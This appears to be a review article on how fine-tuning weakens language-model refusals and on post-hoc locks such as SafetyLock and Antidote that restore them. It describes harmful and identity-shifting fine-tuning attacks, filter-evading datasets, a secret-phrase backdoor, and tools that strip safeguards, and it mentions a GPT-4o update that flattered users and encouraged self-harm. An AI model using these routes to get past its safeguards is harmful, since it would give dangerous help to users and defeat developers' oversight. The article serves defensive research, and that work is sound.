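# Safety locks on fine-tuned AI models, and why they depend on who controls the checkpoint

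## Background: checkpoints, fine-tuning and where safeguards sit

A large language model is a program that writes text by computing with billions of numbers, whose values come from training on examples. Developers train these models to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help. Other people often train them further for their own purposes, which is called fine-tuning and can weaken the refusals, sometimes unintentionally. A post-hoc lock is a defence that tries to restore the refusals after fine-tuning, either by editing the model or by altering its computation while it runs.

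The question is whether such a lock can hold against a user who wants to remove it, and how far that depends on who controls the model. If it does depend on control, it also matters how much of a burden control places on a provider serving thousands of customised models, and what could replace that control once the model is public.

### Weights, checkpoints and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they determine what the model does with any given input. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights, stored as one or more files. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two downloadable models. The larger has 116.8 billion weights and a 60.8 GiB checkpoint, which fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller runs on machines with as little as 16 GB. Anyone who has a checkpoint can copy, edit or run it, and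 a copy works exactly as well as the original.

Fine-tuning starts from a finished checkpoint and continues the training on a smaller dataset. Suppose a firm wants a model that turns questions in plain English into database queries. It collects questions together with the correct queries, and the training procedure adjusts the weights until the model gives the right query a high probability. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the change $\Delta\theta$ to the original weights $\theta$ that minimises

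$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is the user's message in example $i$, $s_i$ the standing instructions that come before it, and $a_i$ the answer the model should give. The formula has no term for safety. The procedure makes the answers in the dataset more likely, whatever they are, and older behaviour survives only to the extent that $\Delta\theta$ happens not to change it.

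Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each customised model is a new checkpoint as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which uses fewer resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small add-on, the adapter. For a table of weights $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapter consists of two thin tables, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the model computes with $W_0 + BA$ in place of $W_0$. The adapter is small because $r$ is very small. A square table with 12,288 rows, the size used in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while an adapter for it with $r = 4$ holds about 98,000.

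This method cut the storage for each customised version of GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB when applied to two kinds of table throughout the model. Storing the original and a hundred versions then takes about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for full fine-tuning. A host can keep the adapters separate and swap them as requests arrive, or add $BA$ to $W_0$ and save the sum as an ordinary full-sized checkpoint.

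Refusal training is also a form of fine-tuning, which the developer does before release. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe the usual training data as harmful questions paired with safe answers. For example, a request for help with a bomb might be paired with a polite refusal. After training on enough pairs, the model also declines requests that were not in the dataset. The refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and knowledge of chemistry, and later fine-tuning adjusts those weights.

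### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from giving harmful help, and a commercial service has several besides refusal training. An input filter checks the user's message before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The provider also monitors traffic for patterns of misuse and closes accounts. For example, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how well automatic graders recognise harmful answers, left proprietary models out of its tests partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions.

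The effects of refusal training are stored in a model's weights, so they come with a downloaded checkpoint. Filters are separate programs that a developer can publish alongside the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider this very valuable, but add that anyone who has the model can trivially disable the filters. The user only has to run the model without them. Monitoring and account bans do not carry over to downloaded copies, because they require all requests to pass through a single point. OpenAI tells firms that build on its downloadable models that they may have to add their own safeguards to match those around its paid services.

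### Who holds which power

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights of a proprietary model stay with the developer or hosts it has chosen, and users can access the model only as a service. In both cases, the developer trains the model, the host runs a copy for users, and the modifier changes a copy. One company may fill all three roles.

A fine-tuning API, a service that trains a model on a customer's data, sits between the two kinds of release. According to Qi and colleagues, the customer of a proprietary model uploads a dataset, the vendor trains the model on it in its own environment, and the customer gets back a new endpoint, which is an address for sending requests. The customer never receives the customised model's weights. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only training setting they could choose was the number of passes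 over the data.

Four powers separate these cases more exactly than the words "open" and "closed" do.

| Power | Open-weight model | Proprietary model | Proprietary model customised through a fine-tuning API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | Anyone who downloads them | Developer and its chosen hosts | Developer and its chosen hosts |
| Changing the weights | Anyone who downloads them | Developer | Provider of the service; the customer supplies data and at most a few settings |
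| Running the model | Anyone with suitable hardware | Developer and its chosen hosts; users send requests | Provider of the service; the customer sends requests to an endpoint |
| Withdrawing the model | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | Developer | Provider of the service |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the last row with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a proprietary model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Taking down the official page would make the model harder to find, but existing copies would keep working.

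Controlling a checkpoint means being able to decide which version runs, change it and withdraw it, while no one else has a usable copy. A company that hosts an open-weight model does not meet the last condition. It can put any filters it likes around the copy on its own servers, but a customer who objects to them can download the same weights and run them somewhere else.

### When a defence can act

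Defences against harmful fine-tuning can act at three stages. Before anyone else has the model, the developer can train it so that later fine-tuning does less damage. This is the aim of work on tamper resistance (the effort it takes to undo a safeguard by changing the weights or the internal computation). During fine-tuning, whoever runs the training can screen the dataset for harmful examples, mix in safe ones, or penalise large changes from the starting weights. After fine-tuning, the host can repair the model, for instance by adding a correction to its weights. Post-hoc locks also act at this last stage.

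*Antibody* (2026), a paper on defending fine-tuning services, treats a defence applied before hand-over as one-time work. According to the paper, a repair after fine-tuning gives the provider more control over the safety of the models it releases, because other defences may work only under particular training settings. However, the provider must then repair, or at least check, every customised model.

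Huang and colleagues give two reasons not to repeat the refusal training after each customer's fine-tuning. The datasets are typically large, so repeating it every time would take too much computing time, and it might make the model worse at the task the customer paid for. Post-hoc locks are meant to be a smaller intervention than full retraining.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench*, a test suite for tamper resistance, that defences applied during and after fine-tuning depend on central control of the fine-tuning. The provider of a fine-tuning API has that control, but whoever modifies an open-weight model runs the training and can leave out both kinds of defence.

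### Measuring harmful compliance

To find out how safe a model is, researchers send it a list of harmful requests and judge the answers. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write a common version of it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{at least one of up to } K \text{ answers to request } i \text{ counts as a success}\right]$$

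where $n$ is the number of requests and the bracket contributes 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The "attack" may be a cunningly worded prompt, or it may be a round of fine-tuning, after which the tester can ask plainly.

This measure can mislead because an answer that doesn't refuse may still be unhelpful. The simplest way to judge answers is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count everything else as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases by keyword search, but in only 2.7% according to a grading model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. They read the selected responses for one of the three models themselves and found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had found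 the same problem earlier, in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. When they tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic against GPT-4, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent text.

A measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. A request with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries, though the model is no less safe on any single try. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken careless comparisons of success rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. They analyse only prompt-based attacks, but the fine-tuning literature has the same problem. In their survey, Huang and colleagues found that papers use different names for essentially the same property and measure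 it in different ways, including moderation models, GPT-4 and keyword search.

The other common measure is a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. Qi and colleagues give GPT-4 the developer's usage policy, the request, the model's response and a scoring guide. GPT-4 assigns 1 to a response that declines or redirects the request, and 5 to one that fulfils it completely. Qi and colleagues report the average score and the harmfulness rate, which is the share of responses that score 5. Models with the same average can have different harmfulness rates. A model that refuses half the requests and completely fulfils the other half averages 3 and has a rate of 50%, while a model whose every response scores 3 has the same average but a rate of zero. Other studies use different thresholds for harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also uses five levels but treats any score of 3 or higher as harmful.

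These scores depend on the model that gives them, and graders tend to overrate harm. Souly and colleagues had five people rate each response and took the median. A GPT-4 judge scored the same responses 0.21 too high on average on a scale from 0 to 1, which is most of a point on the five-point scale. Their own grader, StrongREJECT, gives 0 for a refusal and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the answer is. Its scores were only 0.01 too high on average. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four other automatic judges with 6,642 human labels and found them, on average, barely better than chance. That finding probably overstates the problem for routine grading, because people labelled only responses that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals on which everyone agrees. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and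 Harm Categories* (2026) reports that graders recognise explicit harm such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, which matters if the customised model is a financial adviser.

Neither measure is enough without a test of ordinary ability. A provider doesn't want a defence to make the model worse at the customer's task, so Huang and colleagues pair the harm measure with accuracy on that task. Attacks also need such a test, because a model that has lost its abilities may comply with every request and still give no usable help. Hossain and colleagues therefore limit their main comparison to attacks that lower a model's score by no more than a tenth on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

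## Who removes safeguards by fine-tuning, and what access they have

Hossain and colleagues divide tampering by intent. It is accidental when someone adapts a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its refusals, and malicious when they want the model to comply with harmful requests. Access matters as much as intent for judging a defence, because the provider can step in only when the customer depends on a fine-tuning API. Some users never alter a model themselves but obtain one that somebody else has altered, which makes four cases in all.

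| Who | Aim | Access | Cost | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer who weakens refusals by accident | A model that does the customer's task better | Uploads a dataset to a fine-tuning API, or trains a downloaded copy | Nothing beyond the ordinary price of fine-tuning | With an API, the dataset, the new model and its traffic; with a downloaded copy, nothing |
| A customer who attacks through a fine-tuning API | A model that complies with harmful requests | Uploads a dataset and never receives the weights | Under $0.20 in a 2023 test | The dataset, the new model and its traffic |
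| A person who holds the weights | A model without refusals, for harm, research or private use | Can change any weight and run the model without filters | Minutes on ordinary hardware in a 2026 test | Nothing |
| A user of a model that someone else altered | A model that never refuses, or just a useful model of unknown history | Downloads a finished checkpoint, or sends requests to a host that runs one | A download, or an account with the host | Nothing |

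### Weakening refusals by accident

Fine-tuning does not take safety into account, so even a harmless dataset can weaken a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's downloadable Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained both models for a single pass on Alpaca and on Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit.

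After training on Alpaca, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and that of Llama-2 from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training on Dolly raised the rates somewhat less, to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% for Llama-2. Training Llama-2 on a third dataset, to teach it to answer questions about images, raised its rate from zero to 18.8%.

Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes: the model may forget some of its refusal training as its weights change, or training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to decline. The fine-tuned models complied with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than with other harmful requests. Safety generally declined more when the researchers changed the weights in larger steps, or used smaller batches of examples, than the official Llama-2 guidelines recommend, so a customer who is careless about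 training settings risks weakening the safeguards more than one who follows the guidelines.

The customer may well not notice that fine-tuning has weakened the model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that turns a safe model into a tutor for high-school students and trusts the original refusal training to carry over. If the company only checks whether the tutor teaches well, it may not discover the problem until the tutor gives a student a harmful answer. Screening the dataset would not have helped, because nothing in it was objectionable. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which as few as 100 benign examples severely weakened a model's safety, and notes that such examples can pass toxicity filters.

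Later experiments have found the same effect in other kinds of model. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three models that take sound as input and four harmless datasets. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. That maximum comes from data selected for being close to harmful content, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would experience. It does support a concern Qi and colleagues raised in 2023, that an attacker could search for the harmless dataset that does the most damage.

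Accidental damage to safeguards is usually smaller than deliberate damage. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on benign data, its harmfulness averaged 0.35 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 under malicious attacks. The 0.35 is higher than a real customer would usually see, because the researchers searched for the training settings that produced the most harm.

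### Attacking through a fine-tuning API

A hostile customer of a proprietary model has the same access as a careless one. In their best-known experiment, Qi and colleagues uploaded ten harmful requests, paired with compliant answers, to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The training cost less than $0.20 and raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%. With 100 examples the rate was only slightly higher, at 91.8%. Llama-2's rate rose more gradually, to 50.0% with ten examples and about 80% with fifty. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so both models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general.

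OpenAI was already screening uploaded data at the time, but its checks flagged none of the 100 examples. A stricter filter could have caught them. GPT-4, given the usage policy and prompted to grade the examples, flagged all of them, while OpenAI's public moderation service flagged 17% of the harmful requests and 21% of the answers.

Qi and colleagues then wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful but trained the model to take on a new, obedient identity. Fine-tuning on them raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from zero to as much as 87.3%, and none of the filters they tried, including GPT-4, flagged the examples. A provider that relies on reading the data therefore has to catch people who write data to pass inspection. Hossain and colleagues cite several later attacks of this kind, which conceal a small amount of harmful material among harmless examples or hide the new behaviour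 until a particular input triggers it.

The provider can also add examples of refusals to the training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of these with the 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. The provider can test the finished model too, but tests can miss harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues also trained a model whose harmfulness rate was only 4.2% on plain requests but rose to 63.3% when a secret phrase was added.

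All of these figures are for a 2023 model and the checks OpenAI ran that year. Qi and colleagues informed the company before publishing and expected that it might add protections, so the twenty-cent price is a poor guide to what an attack on a current service would cost. The general point has held up better than the figures. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, concluded in a policy brief on the same research that fine-tuning APIs bring the risk profile of closed models closer to that of open ones. The risks are still not equal, because the provider of a closed model holds the altered checkpoint and can withdraw it.

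In *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how newer fine-tuned models behaved without SafetyLock, the post-hoc lock they were developing. They assumed an attacker who typically works through an API, but tested downloadable models as stand-ins. The unprotected models had the following harmfulness rates on the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues compiled.

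| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Mistral-Large-2 (123B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly harmful | 70.01% | 45.76% | 85.45% |
| Identity-shifting | 53.33% | 15.63% | 92.12% |
| Benign | 54.24% | 30.61% | 49.09% |

Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on 50,000 benign examples from Alpaca left it about as unsafe as fine-tuning it on the ten identity-shifting examples from 2023. The model went through each set five times. A customer with a large dataset and no bad intentions can thus make a model about as unsafe as an attacker with ten examples can.

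The table has no column for the models before fine-tuning, so it shows how unsafe they ended up but not how much of that fine-tuning caused. It also gives no sign that larger models are safer, since the 70-billion-weight model did better than the small one in every row but the 123-billion-weight model did worse in two of the three. The results also depend on how safety is measured. With a different list of requests and keyword search in place of GPT-4, the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B were 49.24%, 38.46% and 42.88%.

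### Holding the weights

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it as often as they like, with no one screening the data or limiting the training settings. Hossain and colleagues took this as their worst case. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, most of them deliberate attacks, and ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of attack and model.

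For every model, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while lowering the MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. Most of the models had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights, but a smaller trial suggests that size offers no protection. After harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.83 for a related model with 8 billion weights.

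These were experts with a computing cluster. Ordinary people used to be held back by a lack of skill, but software has now largely removed that barrier. The Financial Times used a freely available tool to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to its 2026 report *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, carried by The Irish Times. The altered model then answered questions about a lethal poison that the original had refused to discuss. The tool's maker told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

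Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing safeguards once took a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory and now takes only an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400 (WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). His company sells safety testing to AI developers and benefits if the problem looks serious, but the Financial Times test supports his account. Strictly speaking, tools of this sort edit the weights without any fine-tuning. The distinction makes no difference to the developer, because both kinds of change happen on a machine it cannot see.

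Google told the Financial Times that such alteration was "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and pointed to the safety evaluations it carries out before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses a model's capabilities before release and withholds versions that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Neither company described a way to detect or reverse an alteration after release.

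Not everyone who removes safeguards wants to do harm. Schwartz mentioned cybersecurity research and catching criminals as legitimate uses, and a researcher at NCITE, a counterterrorism consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, said that police might simulate possible terrorist attacks. The tool's maker objects on principle to a handful of companies deciding what a model may discuss. A defence that acts on the weights affects these users and a poisoner alike, and the developer has no account details or request history to tell them apart.

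### Using a model that someone else has altered

Altering a model takes some effort, even if only a little, but only one person has to do it because others can download the result. Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, listed over 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed with one popular technique when NPR looked in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, WXXI News reported. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that the site had more than 6,500 in July. He counted models carrying any of three labels, a broader group than NPR's, so the difference between the two figures does not measure growth. The platform had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many other altered models remained available.

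The maker of the tool that the Financial Times tested told the newspaper that people had used the tool to create more than 3,500 models since its release in 2025, and that others had downloaded those models 13 million times. If his figures are right, each model averages about 3,700 downloads. The number of downloads is not the number of users, because one person may download many models or the same model repeatedly, and some people will try a model once out of curiosity. Still, it seems likely that far more people use altered models than make them.

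Little is known about how people use these altered models, since the models run on private computers and need no internet connection. NPR's evidence of misuse is anecdotal. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended the tool to a user who wanted help with scam calls. These cases show that people with bad intentions know about altered models, but not how often they use them or whether the models help.

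Users no longer need to download anything, either. SC Media describes a start-up that offers altered open-weight models through a browser or an API, for testing the security of other systems. Because the start-up hosts the models, it could in principle filter requests and close accounts. It lets customers add filters of their choice and says it is working on preventing violence, but it has not introduced robust identity checks. The company that trained the original model is not involved in the service.

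Other people end up with an altered model by accident. An organisation may pick a fine-tuned model from a public site because it writes code well, without knowing how its maker trained it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can also help an attacker. Someone well-meaning may weaken a model unintentionally, then publish it or run it as a service, where a malicious user finds it.

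Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested the safety of small public models derived from Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. The eight in the Llama group scored on average 4.9 points lower for safety than Meta's refusal-trained version. One of the eight was the raw model from before refusal training, which was never safe, and without it the average loss is about 3.1 points. Individual results ranged from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2. The Qwen group showed no average loss of safety.

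These losses are much smaller than those in the laboratory experiments, but Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models by hand, so the averages do not describe public models in general. The one model in the Llama group whose name advertised that its refusals were gone scored only 1.9 points below Meta's version. This is a single very small model, but it shows that a label may not reflect how a model behaves, which is a reason for some caution about counts based on labels.

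### Does it matter if the model knows nothing dangerous?

A model that cannot explain how to grow a pathogen is no more dangerous for being willing to try. The altered models in circulation are also less capable than the best proprietary ones, so one can object that refusals are beside the point. Training a model to comply can also reduce its ability. In one of Hossain and colleagues' runs, which maximised compliance without regard to ability, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%.

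Dombrowski and colleagues therefore measure knowledge and willingness together:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance rate}$$

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. In case one does, the toolkit ignores the reply and uses whichever of the four options has the highest probability under the model. The compliance rate comes from a separate list of openly dangerous requests, 283 of them about biological weapons. The safety gap is a model's effective dangerous capability after someone removes its safeguards, minus that of the original model.

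They applied the measure to Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from around 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. However, removing them raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically below 5% to up to 95%. If every altered model complied at that highest rate, the smallest would score about 0.52 and the largest about 0.81, while most of the originals score below 0.05 whatever their size. The gap between altered and original models therefore widens as models grow. Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights showed the same pattern.

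So the objection is strongest for small models and weakens as larger models are released. In these two families, refusal training left the knowledge in place and only made the models less likely to output it. Open-weight models are also less than a year behind the best proprietary ones, according to NPR's account of the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned.

The absolute scores are less reliable than the trend. Random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so a model that complied but had no relevant knowledge would score about 0.24. Picking the right option is also much easier than writing instructions that someone could follow, and a multiple-choice test cannot measure whether a model can write them. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless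 ones used in their place. A direct test would need realistic dangerous requests with expert answers. They know of no such test and think publishing one could be a security risk.

Fine-tuning to remove safeguards also made models worse at answering harmless trivia questions. A grading model typically rated their answers 10 to 30 percentage points lower than before, though their multiple-choice scores hardly changed. The loss was smaller in larger models, and a removal method that involves no training caused almost none.

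Some harms require no specialist knowledge. In the tests The Irish Times reported, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. Helping with a scam call requires no chemistry either. Samuel Hunter, senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that he was more worried about encouragement than information. He had seen altered models respond to a bomb plot with cheerful approval, and feared the effect on someone with nobody else to talk to.

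## Post-hoc locks: how safety is restored after fine-tuning

A post-hoc lock restores a model's refusals after fine-tuning, so it requires a finished checkpoint and access to the model's internals. A filter works outside the model and reads only text, so it can screen the traffic of any model. Mixing refusal examples into a customer's dataset and tamper-resistant training by the developer both happen before fine-tuning is over. Repeating the refusal training after the customer's fine-tuning would also count as a post-hoc lock, and it works well, but the locks that researchers have proposed aim for the same result with much less computing.

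A lock applied after fine-tuning has the advantage of not depending on the customer's training settings. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences that act before or during fine-tuning, and all four weakened when the training took larger steps or made more passes over the data. One of them, Lisa, alternates between training on the customer's data and on refusal examples. The researchers tested it on a model learning to solve school maths problems from data with some harmful examples mixed in. With the smallest steps, the model gave harmful answers to 52.3% of the test requests. With the largest steps, it did so for 77.3%, close to the 79.8% for a model with no defence. Small steps don't solve the problem, because the model then learned very little. It solved only 4.0% of the maths problems, compared with 24.7% after the largest steps.

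### SafetyLock: measuring a safety direction

Zhu and colleagues developed SafetyLock, which works on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while turning a request into an answer. Unlike the weights, activations change with every request. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, units that work in parallel and bring in information from earlier tokens. SafetyLock is based on the assumption that the activations of some heads differ clearly between safe and unsafe answers.

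To find these heads, Zhu and colleagues use a dataset of questions that each come with a safe and an unsafe response. One question invites the model to agree that a celebrity is an idiot. The safe response declines to give an opinion, and the unsafe one agrees. The researchers run both responses through the original model, which no customer has fine-tuned yet, and record the activations of every head. For each head they train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell from that head's activations alone whether a response is safe:

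$$P(y=1 \mid x_l^h) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(w_l^h \cdot x_l^h + b_l^h)\right)}$$

Here $x_l^h$ is the list of activations of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $w_l^h$ and $b_l^h$ are numbers that the probe learns. If $y=1$ stands for a safe response, the result is the probability that the response is safe. The researchers train the probes on 60% of the data and measure their accuracy on the other 40%. They keep the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes, 24 in Llama-3-8B and 48 in Llama-3-70B.

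For each of these heads they calculate a safety direction, which is the average difference between its activations on safe and unsafe responses:

$$\theta_l^h = \frac{1}{Nr}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\left(x_{l,h}^{\text{safe},i,j} - x_{l,h}^{\text{unsafe},i,j}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of question pairs, and the average covers the last $r$ tokens of each response. Suppose a head produced only two numbers, which averaged 3 and 1 on safe responses and 1 and 2 on unsafe ones. Its safety direction would be $(2, -1)$. Moving the head's activations in that direction raises the first number and lowers the second, which makes them more like those of a safe response.

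Extracting the directions takes two to ten minutes, and the provider has to do it only once for each original model, provided the same directions still work in the copies that customers have fine-tuned. Zhu and colleagues argue that they should, because fine-tuning on a limited dataset shifts the activations only a little. If it shifts the activations for safe and unsafe responses by about the same amount, the difference between them stays nearly constant.

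They checked this in the head of Llama-3-8B with the most accurate probe. The direction from unsafe to safe looked much the same after harmful, identity-shifting and benign fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, stayed below $10^{-5}$. A result from one head, picked because it separated the responses best, is weak evidence about the others. The finished lock's performance on three different models is stronger evidence that the directions transfer.

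### Adding the direction to a fine-tuned copy

SafetyLock comes in two versions. The online version adds the safety direction while the model is writing:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} Q_l^h\,(x_l^h + \delta_l^h), \qquad \delta_l^h = \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h$$

This is the ordinary computation of a layer's attention heads, except that the lock adds $\delta_l^h$. The vector $x_l$ holds the activations that enter layer $l$, and $x_l^h$ is the shorter vector that head $h$ computes from them. The matrix $Q_l^h$ converts that shorter vector back to full size, and the sum runs over all the heads in the layer. The added term $\delta_l^h$ points along the safety direction $\theta_l^h$ in the selected heads and is zero in the rest. The factor $\sigma_l^h$ is the standard deviation of the activations along the safety direction, so the lock adds more where the activations vary more. The provider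 sets the overall strength, $\alpha$.

The added term doesn't depend on the user's message, which makes the offline version possible. A provider can multiply the term by $Q_l^h$ in advance and add the result to the layer's bias $\beta_l$, a fixed list of numbers that the layer adds to its output for every token:

$$\beta_l^{\text{locked}} = \beta_l + \sum_{h} Q_l^h\,\delta_l^h$$

This edit takes less than 0.01 seconds for each fine-tuned copy and needs no graphics processor. The locked model then runs like any other checkpoint. With the online version, the provider can change the strength at any time without editing the checkpoint again.

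Strengthening the intervention reduces harmfulness only up to a point. In tests on the two Llama models, harmfulness fell steeply as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 4, then gradually increased as $\alpha$ rose further. Adding heads had a similar effect. With six heads, the harmfulness rate of Llama-3-8B fell from 70% to around 15%. Results continued to improve up to about 24 heads but were slightly worse with 96. Zhu and colleagues suggest that too strong an intervention disrupts the boundaries the model learned in its original refusal training.

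### How well SafetyLock worked

Zhu and colleagues applied the lock to the three models whose safety they had already damaged with harmful, identity-shifting and benign data. They tested the locked models on two lists of harmful requests. GPT-4 graded the responses to HEx-PHI, a list of 330 requests compiled by Qi and colleagues, and they used a keyword search to grade the responses to the 520 requests in AdvBench. Before locking, harmfulness rates on HEx-PHI ranged from 15.63% to 92.12%. Each cell below gives the harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI after locking, followed by the attack success rate on AdvBench.

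| Model after locking | Explicitly harmful data | Identity-shifting data | Benign data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.33% / 0.19% | 1.21% / 5.19% | 0.03% / 0.19% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.64% / 3.33% | 5.58% / 1.67% | 5.15% / 1.15% |
| Mistral-Large-2 (123B) | 1.52% / 16.92% | 0% / 10.00% | 5.15% / 1.82% |

For Llama-3-8B after benign fine-tuning, the harmfulness rate fell from 54.24% to 0.03%. These figures appear as attack success rates in the paper's introduction but as harmfulness rates in its results table. The 0.03% is probably a misprint, since even one harmful answer out of 330 would give 0.30%. Four other entries in the table don't match a whole number of requests either, so differences of one percentage point or less between entries mean little. Such errors are much too small to explain the overall drop.

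The lock worked less well on Mistral-Large-2 after explicitly harmful training, reducing the attack success rate from 80.77% to 16.92%. The harmfulness rate was only 1.52%, but it counts only answers with the worst score of 5. The average score was 2.28. If every other answer had been a clean refusal, the average would have been about 1.06, so many of the answers must have been partly harmful.

The lock still worked when the model was fine-tuned on more harmful data. After 10,000 harmful examples, the unprotected model had an attack success rate of 62.31% on AdvBench, and the locked one 3.46%. The lock also stopped most prompts designed to get past refusals. Four published methods for writing such prompts succeeded against the unprotected fine-tuned Llama-3-8B in 70% to 98% of cases, and against the locked one in 2% to 14%.

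SafetyLock caused little over-refusal in a test on 500 ordinary instructions, even though it pushes every answer, including harmless ones, in the same direction. The locked model responded normally to 98.1% of the instructions, compared with 99.4% before locking. Its accuracy on simple arithmetic problems fell from 86.33% to 85.57%. An older method that edits selected weights lowered the rate of normal responses to 26.8%.

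### Pruning, perturbing and rerouting

Antidote removes weights instead of shifting activations. Huang and colleagues assume that certain weights are responsible for harmful answers, and that setting those weights to zero will stop the answers however they arose. To find the weights, they run a set of harmful requests with harmful answers, $D$, through the fine-tuned model and give every weight $w_j$ a score:

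$$\text{score}_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X \in D} |w_j| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

$X_j$ is the input that reaches the weight while the model processes example $X$. A weight scores highly if it is large and receives strong inputs from harmful text. Antidote sets the highest-scoring fraction of the weights to zero.

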